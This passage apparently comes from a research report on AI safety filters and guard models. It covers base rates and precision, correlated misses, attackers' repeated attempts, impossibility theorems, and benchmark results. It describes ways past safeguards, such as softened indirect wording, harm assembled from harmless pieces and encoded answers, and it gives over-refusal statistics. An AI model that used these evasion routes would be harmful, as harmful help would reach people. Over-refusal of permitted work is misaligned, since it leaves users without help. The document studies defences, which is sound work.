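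The ratio *r*/*f* also explains why a filter with lower recall can be more useful. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares models that check citations for fabrication. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fabrications but raised far fewer false alarms, so its precision would be more than twice as high.

Precision limits what an operator can reasonably do with a flag. Suspending an account after one flag would, in the starting case, punish about 53 innocent people for every guilty one. Human review of every flag at one minute each would take about 850 hours. A second automatic check would cost less, and if it caught 90% of the harmful exchanges and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, 855 right flags and 500 mistaken ones would remain, a precision of 63%. But the only harmless exchanges that reach the second filter are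 those the first one flagged, so its false positive rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its value in a cascade. If it flagged 20% of the harmless exchanges it received, 10,000 mistaken flags would remain and precision would be 8%.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows how much traffic is harmful, which is hard to measure when the filter misses some of it. The 0.05% in the example is the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newer filter flagged. If harm in that traffic were as rare as in the example, nearly all of those flags would have been mistaken.

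### Repeated checks on the same user

False alarms add up over the messages in a session, as they do over the segments of a long document. If each message has a probability *f* of a false alarm, independently of the others, all *n* messages in a session pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one interruption is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.05% and *n* = 20, this is about 1%. If *f* were 0.38%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, and all the refusals were mistaken, it would be 7.3%. Even at 0.05%, an agent that works through 1,000 separately checked steps has a 39% chance of being interrupted, so a rate that rarely interrupts a chat can make automated work unreliable.

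The formula treats all users alike. Suppose instead that every false alarm falls on the 1% of users whose work resembles something forbidden. The filter flags 5% of their messages and none of anyone else's. If everyone sends equally many messages, the average false-alarm rate is still 0.05%, but each of these users now has a 64% chance of interruption in a session of 20 messages. Over ten such sessions, at least one interruption is almost certain.

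Across the whole service, 0.64% of sessions would contain an interruption, compared with the 1% that the formula predicts. The formula overstates the number of interrupted sessions because clustered false alarms often land in a session that the filter has already interrupted. It also understates the risk to the affected users by a factor of 64. With unequal rates, the right expression multiplies each message's own chance of passing:

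1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Even this assumes that false alarms are independent, which is often untrue within a conversation. The messages share a subject, and an exchange classifier takes the earlier ones into account. A phrase that caused one false alarm may therefore cause another, even if the user rephrases the last question, because the phrase is still in the conversation. Operators can detect clustering by user and by session if they count flags for each, as well as per message.

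### One threshold for unlike users

A filter that is right less than 2% of the time can still be worth running, because its two kinds of error have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, given everything known about it. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, or

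p / (1 − p) > C_false / C_miss

The filter should therefore act when the odds of harm exceed the damage from a false alarm divided by the damage from a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should act once the odds pass 1 to 1,000. The average flag in the first example has odds of about 1 to 53, well above that threshold.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measures a similar break-even point for monitors that flag apparent errors in a model's reasoning so that the model reconsiders. A false alarm can disrupt sound reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was easily disrupted, at least 56% of the flags had to be right before the monitor improved accuracy. Another model became more accurate even when more than 70% of the flags were wrong.

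The odds of harm depend on the text and on who is likely to have sent it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm = prior odds × strength of evidence

The prior odds come from the rate of harmful intent among similar users. The strength of evidence, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable such a text is from a harmful user than from a harmless one. Combining the two rules gives the evidence that the filter should require:

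strength of evidence > (C_false / C_miss) / prior odds

Suppose that one message in 100,000 from anonymous accounts has a harmful purpose, compared with one in a million from hospital staff, and that a miss is again 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter should then act on anonymous messages when the strength of evidence passes about 100, and on hospital staff's messages when it passes about 1,000. The threshold for hospital staff is ten times as high because their messages are a tenth as likely to be harmful.

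If a message with an evidence strength of 300 comes from an anonymous account, its odds of harm are about 3 in 1,000, and letting it through has three times the expected loss of blocking it. If it comes from the hospital, the odds are about 0.3 in 1,000, and blocking it has over three times the expected loss of letting it through. No shared threshold is right for both groups: 100 blocks too many hospital messages, 1,000 passes too many anonymous ones, and 300 does both, though each over a narrower range of evidence strengths.

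If a filter's score is a well-calibrated probability, two thresholds ten times apart in evidence are about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) apart on the logit scale. Scores of 50% and 91% are this far apart, though the second is less than twice the first.

The damage from a compromise threshold depends on how many messages fall between the two correct thresholds. If the filter found either overwhelming evidence of harm or almost none in nearly every message, sharing a threshold would matter little. The damage comes from ambiguous requests, which security researchers and toxicologists often send.

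An operator could also give the filter reliable information about the user and let it calculate the odds of harm directly. One threshold on those odds would then suit both groups, if each kind of error did the same harm in both. The operator would have to check the information, as in trusted access, because attackers would also claim to work in a hospital if typing it were enough. The derivation also leaves out objections to treating individuals according to their group's average, and it assumes that attackers do not change their behaviour when the threshold changes.

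### Many attempts against one filter

Attackers can repeat a request as often as the operator allows. If each attempt has a probability *q* of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000, a thousand attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and ten thousand give 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over a million attempts, *q* would have to be about 1 in 100 million. A few thousand test prompts without a failure are far too few to show that *q* is that low.

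In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such risks from small samples. They recorded the probability that each query would produce the dangerous behaviour, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. In most of their misuse experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which required no repeated sampling. The highest probability in a set of queries rises as the set grows, and they found that the rise is fairly regular.

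If the probability for the most dangerous query is written as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies *k* by roughly the same factor. Suppose *k* is 6 for the worst of 100 queries and 5 for the worst of 1,000, a factor of 5/6. The forecast for *k* is then 4.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.5 for 100,000. The worst query's probability would rise from one in a million among 100 queries to about one in 3,000 among 100,000. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts by fitting a line, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to the ten highest probabilities in their small sample.

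They tested the method on queries written by a language model about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They also forecast the chance that at least one query in a deployment would succeed, using a formula with the same form as the one for unequal false alarms. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical model.

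Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work. For example, 90,000 queries with a 1-in-50,000 chance each would produce at least one success 83% of the time. Their method is therefore more informative than counting failures in a small test, but a factor of 20 is too coarse for a precise safety guarantee. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries. The simulated attackers did not learn from refusals, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the study covered language models rather than filters. An attacker who adapts can raise *q* between attempts, while an operator can lower *N* by suspending suspicious accounts.

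Sharing a filter increases the number of companies that one successful attack can expose. Suppose 100 companies use a language model and attackers make 10,000 attempts in total, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%, whether the companies have separate filters or share one. If each company has its own independently built filter and faces 100 attempts, the expected number of exposed companies is about 1. If they all use one shared configuration, any bypass works against all 100, so the expected number is 63.

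Repair favors the shared filter, because its provider can fix a bypass for every company at once. If the provider did so within a day, the expected exposure would be 63 company-days, compared with about 60 if separate companies each took two months. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly someone notices and repairs a bypass. It also depends on how well bypasses transfer, since companies with the same filter may still use different base models and instructions. A single provider also sees all 10,000 attempts, whereas each separate company sees only its own 100.

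### What a second filter adds

An operator may put two filters in place and let either of them block. A harmful request then gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The probability that two filters both miss an attack is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much more often they fail together than independent filters would. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and the two are independent, both miss 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. An operator who only multiplied the miss rates would understate the risk more than fivefold.

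The second filter still reduces the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 5.5%. However, it misses 55% of the attacks that the first filter misses, instead of 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stress in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that positive correlation shrinks the benefit of another layer without necessarily removing it.

Two filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for both. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 82% of those. Suppose also that the filters err independently within each type. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall, but 6.8% of attacks pass both, a correlation of 0.64. An attacker who learns to use only the hard type gets past both filters 67% of the time. Miss rates and correlations thus depend on the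 mix of attacks, which attackers choose.

The correlation coefficient is also easy to misread when the filters differ in strength. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other 1%, *ρ* cannot exceed about 0.30. At that maximum, the weaker filter misses every attack that the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection, even though 0.30 may look modest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the formula applies when both filters judge the same input in parallel. In many real systems, however, one component changes the text before the next receives it. Tests that attack each filter separately, with different prompts, also do not provide the correlation the formula needs. This report covers measured correlations and attacks on complete systems alongside the evidence on adaptive attackers.

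The arithmetic for false alarms is similar, but here correlation between filters reduces the total. If either of two filters can block a message and each flags 0.05% of harmless messages, together they flag about 0.1% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they flag 0.075%, because more of their mistakes fall on the same messages.

In a simple cascade, an attack succeeds if *either* filter misses it, so correlation between the filters reduces missed attacks instead of increasing them. With two miss rates of 10%, independent filters would let through 19% of attacks, and filters with a correlation of 0.5 would let through 14.5%.

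### When the filter computes less than the model

This arithmetic does not rule out a filter with very low error rates. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that a filter this accurate that also takes little compute does not always exist. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

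Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the base model. The filter's designer can query the model during training but cannot inspect its internal workings. The filter must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, which is varied enough that the filter cannot rely on a short list of approved prompts. Under these conditions, they proved that there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can reliably distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

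The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a chosen amount of sequential computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers generally believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it. The puzzles can be made hard enough that the model can solve them but the filter doesn't have time to. Giving the filter more time would remove this difference, but the filter would then lose the advantage of using less computation than the model.

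*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a talk Gluch gave at MIT, states the required gap more exactly. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than tᵉ steps, for some exponent *e* between 0 and 1. For example, if *e* were one half and the model took a million steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a thousand. A filter that always used a tenth of the model's steps would not be covered.

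That leaves open whether the gap between real filters and real models is large enough to matter. Ball and colleagues argue that such a gap is realistic because guard models are much smaller than the models they protect. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adds that a model may reason at length while its filter has to decide quickly. If a filter were as capable as the model, an operator might as well use the filter instead, and would then have to ensure that the filter itself was safe.

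The theorem's other limitation is its choice of model. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the proof adds specially designed behaviour to an ordinary model and does not show that models already in use have the same weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem by presenting it as covering every filter-based system, present and future.

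Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work with any model, so one counterexample defeats a general guarantee. They also mention a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that experts considered contrived until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Their reply is strongest for a regulator or customer who has to filter a model that someone else built, possibly dishonestly. A developer that trains both the model and the filter has much less reason to expect the specially designed behaviour.

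A second theorem covers filters on answers and holds even when they run longer than the model. It concerns harm that is itself very hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if the harm in an answer is easy to see. The theorem is therefore more relevant to advice with hidden consequences than to recognisable weapons instructions.

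They conclude that safety cannot come from filters that lack access to the model's internals. Activation probes have that access, so the proofs do not apply to them directly, but this is not evidence that probes withstand attack.

### Harm assembled from permitted parts

A filter can also judge every message correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe attackers who obtain a forbidden result in pieces, each of them harmless alone, through separate conversations. They write the forbidden result as

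w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where the *e*'s are the pieces and *S* is the structure that combines them. A filter that examines one conversation at a time never receives the whole, and blocking every possible piece would make the model nearly useless.

The argument assumes that the attacker already knows the structure and which harmless requests will produce the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can be demanding. For example, any text can be assembled from letters, but a model that supplies the letters hasn't helped the attacker, who must already know the text to arrange them. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to make and easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues do not estimate how often that happens and recommend judging it case by case.

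Linking messages can recover some of the missing evidence. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker who needs several pieces, and that 1% of harmless users request any particular piece in a given month. One such request multiplies the odds of harmful intent by 100, to 1 in 10,000. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, those odds are too low to justify action. A request for a second piece multiplies the odds by another 100, to 1 in 100, which is enough. The second multiplication assumes that harmless users request the pieces independently, but a programmer who needs one piece may well need the next. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts, and monitoring each account separately would not connect them.

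Glukhov and colleagues prove two further limits, one of which concerns programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. A filter that had to judge arbitrary programs by their behaviour would therefore make mistakes. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but the behaviour of programs is still hard to check in practice.

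The other limit concerns encoded answers. If the model can follow any instructions for encoding text, and the user might know how to decode the result, then a filter that sees only the answer cannot rule out a hidden harmful message. It could guarantee safety only by blocking every answer. Real models do not follow such instructions perfectly, and the proof does not cover filters that examine the prompt and answer together, as exchange classifiers do. Glukhov and colleagues expect those filters to remain vulnerable to harmful content assembled from parts, and they recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

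Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard*, examine how much such results imply. They prove that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Otherwise every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, though these mistakes can still be extremely rare in use. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted answers as one likes, but knowing that it exists does not provide a way to build it.

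The impossibility theorems thus set no minimum error rate, and a low measured error rate does not contradict them. A low average error also gives little reassurance about attackers, who do not pick their prompts at random. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here *α* is the probability that the user is an attacker, *σ* is the probability that an attacker gets something forbidden past the filter, and *λ* is the smallest loss this causes. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 10% of the time, and each success causes at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. Over 100 million uses it is at least $100 million, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic. An operator has to estimate *σ* by testing the filter against people trying to defeat it.

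Software can still enforce some rules about actions exactly. If a company forbids its assistant to send email outside the firm, software that sees every outgoing message and can block it needs only to check the address, whatever text led the model to write the message. The guarantee disappears if the rule instead forbids *harmful* messages, because the software must then judge what each message means.

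## What fixed test sets show about accuracy

Most published accuracy figures for guard models come from fixed test sets, which are lists of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Every guard receives the same prompts, so researchers can compare guards directly and with little effort. But the prompts don't change in response to what a filter blocks, as an adaptive attacker's would.

### Scoring a guard on labelled prompts

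Researchers collect harmful prompts, often from public benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and ordinary prompts, often from WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations. They run the guard on the ordinary prompts and use its scores to choose a threshold. To allow false alarms on 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, they set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. They then run the guard on the harmful prompts and report its recall at that threshold. Researchers compute AUROC from the same two sets of scores.

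This procedure works only if a guard's scores vary smoothly. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that reasoned before giving its verdict scored 99.8% of items at almost exactly 0 or 1. No threshold could separate its confident mistakes from its correct flags, and with a 1% limit on false alarms, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. A guard that gave a label without reasoning had smoother scores, so an operator could adjust its threshold.

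### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A false positive rate also depends on how difficult the harmless prompts are, and over-refusal sets make them difficult on purpose. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible, and uses an automated pipeline to generate many prompts that provoke it.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier, much smaller set, written by hand. It has 250 safe questions of ten kinds. Some use a violent verb for something innocent, such as killing weeds, and others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The set also has 200 unsafe questions, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Most of these are safe questions with a few words changed.

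Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, not filters. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. The researchers attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Those models are now three years old, but the questions are still used to test guards, which can make the same mistake.

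*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) gives another reason for over-refusal. A guard that judges only the request has to treat the answer as potentially harmful, although the base model might have refused or replied with a warning. For models that accept images as well as text, Li and Zhan built a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the *answer* will be harmful. This helps most when the model would have given a useful, safe answer. If the model would have refused anyway, the user gets no help with either kind of guard.

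### Harmful requests that the model would answer

Flagging a request that the base model would refuse anyway prevents no harm, so a filter's recall matters most on requests that the model would answer. Karne (2026) measured recall on those requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version does nothing to soften it. One of the three was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing. Two people also examined 100 sets. One judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% of them, and the other in 100%.

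Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 requests in their indirect form, 71 in their direct form and 12 in their blunt form. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Softer requests might have received milder answers, so Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. Both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

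Seven monitors screened the same requests. Four were guard models that received only the prompt. Two were activation probes. One used the last token of the request, and the other, an attention probe, learned which tokens to weight. The seventh, Latent Guard, compared the base model's activations with its average activations on known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set every threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

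The first three columns of figures below are for the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests each monitor let through in a form that Gemma answered.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
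| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Softer wording made Gemma more likely to answer requests and the monitors less likely to flag them. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 99% of all the requests in their blunt form and 40% in their indirect form.

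Karne compared requests within eight categories of harm because the answered and refused requests also differed in subject, and the gap might have arisen from Gemma mostly answering requests on milder subjects. For the four guard models combined, the gap appeared in every category, although it was small for cyberattacks. A second base model, Qwen3-32B, answered more requests than Gemma, and the best guard missed 195 of the 470 that Qwen answered only in a softer form.

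Two features of the design limit what these numbers can show. First, an indirect version could include a hypothetical or a pretext, so the study measures the combined effect of softer vocabulary and innocent framing. Second, all seven monitors judged only the request, before the base model replied. Karne did not test an exchange classifier, which would have judged the harmful answer as well.

### Why AUROC hid the misses

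WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but still missed more than half of those that Gemma answered. To see how this can happen, suppose every harmful request scores higher than exactly 98% of ordinary prompts. The AUROC is then 0.98, but a threshold that flags only the top-scoring 1% of ordinary prompts catches none of the harmful requests. Many of the indirect requests evidently scored above most ordinary prompts but below the top-scoring 1%.

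The wording of the benchmark requests also hid the problem. Of the 647 original requests, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and 14 were indirect. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 as originally written, so standard recall is mostly measured on requests that the model would have refused without a filter. On the blunt versions, six of the seven monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Karne argues that the model and the monitors share a weakness, because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne calculated the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between blunt and indirect versions of the same request. Adding that difference to the guard's activations as it processed other indirect requests raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, and random changes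 of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that bluntness can determine whether Qwen3Guard flags a request, but Karne did not repeat the experiment on other guards.

### Why a second monitor barely helped

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. With its threshold set to allow the same rate of false alarms, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116.

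Both monitors needed stricter thresholds to stay within the 1% limit together. The pair then missed 163 requests, ten more than the single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184.

Karne attributes this to a common blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than independent monitors would. For the best pair, however, the limit on false alarms mattered more. Karne calculates that this pair would have missed 149 requests even if its two monitors had failed independently, only four fewer than the single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings, instead of letting either one flag a request, reduced the misses to 133. No other pair beat the best single monitor this way.

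An operator could also accept more false alarms, though few public services could block one ordinary message in ten. At that 10% false positive rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272.

### What retraining achieved and what it cost

Retraining helped much more than stacking. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested them on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The second column below covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in indirect form.

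| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
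| Harmful and harmless requests, both at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts labelled safe | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

When only the harmful requests appeared at three levels, the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts with such wording. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels nearly eliminated these false positives and kept recall at 89%.

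The remaining problem was false alarms on safe prompts that contain alarming words. The retrained guard flagged 9.4% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 0.4% before retraining. To reduce these false alarms, Karne added 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones to the training data. False alarms on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point, and the guard lost all it had gained on the 24 other test sets. Its recall on attacks that use persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts approach sensitive subjects indirectly, as persuasive attacks do, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

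Karne got a better compromise by rewriting harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels and penalising the guard for changing its original scores on harmless text. This version had 88% recall on the answered requests and flagged 4.8% of the XSTest questions. Its recall on persuasive attacks was 23%, lower than without the additions but well above the original guard's 8%.

The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates the benefit for an operator, because the same language model wrote the indirect wording in both the training and test requests. The rise from 44% to 55% on test sets from elsewhere is a better guide. The drawbacks also varied between guards. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on the answered requests from 5% to 90%, but it then flagged 30% of the XSTest questions.

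### Eighteen guards on prompts, reasoning and answers

Karne gave every monitor the same limit on false alarms. Many comparisons instead accept each guard's own verdict and report the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models in *TRACE*. They sampled 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, taking the harmful ones from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from WildChat. Four reasoning models, two of them altered to suppress refusals, then generated step-by-step reasoning and answers. This gave 5,000 usable combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer, and three other language models labelled each part by majority vote.

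The guards' average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. Reasoning needs its own check if users can read it, because a filter on the answer alone can miss a harmful method that the model works out in its reasoning before refusing in its answer.

Guards with mediocre scores often had opposite faults. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged harmless material much more often than they missed harmful material. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and a small version of gpt-oss-safeguard mostly missed things. The guards with the highest F1 had more even error rates:

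| Material | Guard with the highest F1 | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

PolyGuard-8B's precision on prompts was 92%, but 57% of the prompts were harmful. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, it would be about 1%.

F1 can also favour a guard that flags everything. On prompts that disguise a request with an encoding, PolyGuard-8B's F1 fell from 91% to 5%, while both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.32%. The two ShieldGemma models also had identical scores on the matching reasoning and answers, as they would if both flagged every item. In that case, their score implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts were labelled harmful, although the prompts came from a collection of attacks. The models that labelled the test may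 have failed to decode many of them.

### How rankings change with the test set

A guard that flags fewer harmless prompts than another on one test set can flag more on a different set. *PGuard* (2026), Alibaba's report on a guard that uses the base model's activations, compares how often different guards flag prompts from over-refusal sets and from more ordinary sources. Of the four sources below, only WildChat records what users sent to a chatbot, since Alpaca is a collection of instructions for training models.

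| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| GradSafe | 14.9% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

PolyGuard flagged about a quarter as many of the safe questions in XSTest as GradSafe did, so an operator choosing between them on that result would prefer PolyGuard. But on WildChat, PolyGuard flagged ten times as many prompts as GradSafe. YuFeng-XGuard flagged almost none of the prompts in OR-Bench but more than a tenth of those in WildChat.

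GradSafe also misses many harmful prompts, so its low rate on WildChat doesn't make it the better guard. On one set of jailbreaks its F1 was 38%, compared with 86% for PolyGuard. Some of the flags on WildChat may have been correct, because people send harmful messages to chatbots and automatic labels miss some of them.

Differences in thresholds explain part of the disagreement. *PGuard* mostly uses the guards' default settings and counts Qwen3Guard's intermediate label, "controversial", as unsafe. Under those rules, Qwen3Guard flagged 12.9% of the safe XSTest questions. Karne counted only the "unsafe" label and limited the guard to flagging 1% of WildChat. Qwen3Guard then flagged 0.4% of the same XSTest questions.

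A guard's accuracy also depends on the source of its training data. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one guard design separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three.

| Training data | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
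| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

Each version did best on the test from its own dataset. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, the version trained on that dataset led the others by more than 13 points. A guard's lead on a benchmark may therefore reflect how closely its training data resembled the test.

### Thresholds set on other people's traffic

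An operator who adopts a published threshold relies on another group's assumptions about what ordinary traffic looks like. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for five detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. They then measured the rate on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four base models it protected. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and base model.

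Resetting the thresholds on real traffic brought the false positive rates close to 5% but lowered recall. Across twelve kinds of jailbreak, for example, a linear probe on Llama 2 caught an average of 71% of prompts, down from 95%. At a 1% false positive rate it caught 36%, despite an average AUROC of 0.95.

A small change in a filter's threshold can greatly change how much of one kind of attack it catches. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one kind of jailbreak at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Repairs can also have side effects. On Llama 3, MTK caught only 0.2% of the same kind of jailbreak. MTK compares each prompt with stored examples, and after Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of these with ones resembling the attack, it caught 100%, but its average recall on the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. In a shared filter, a repair for an attack on one customer could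 therefore weaken the protection of the others.

Even two collections of real conversations can require different thresholds. Karne's WildChat thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large log of chatbot use. An operator could truthfully report a 1% false positive rate with thresholds that flag 1% of either log, but setting them on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of WildChat raised WildGuard's misses among the 344 requests from 177 to 258, and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330.

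Tests at equal thresholds show only which guard catches more of a particular list of harmful requests for the same share of flags on a particular pool of traffic. Recall against a determined attacker is probably lower than the reported figures, because Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks that were not adapted to the detectors, and Karne's rewrites took no account of how the monitors responded. An operator can fairly easily measure a guard's flag rate on its own traffic, but measuring recall there is harder because it requires examples of harmful requests from the operator's own users, including those the current filter misses.

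## Tests against attackers who adapt

An attacker who can resend a request can learn which parts the filter blocks, even if it returns only a yes or no, and reword only those parts. A fixed test set doesn't include this kind of adaptation, so a filter can have high recall on it and still fail against an attacker who makes a few hundred attempts.

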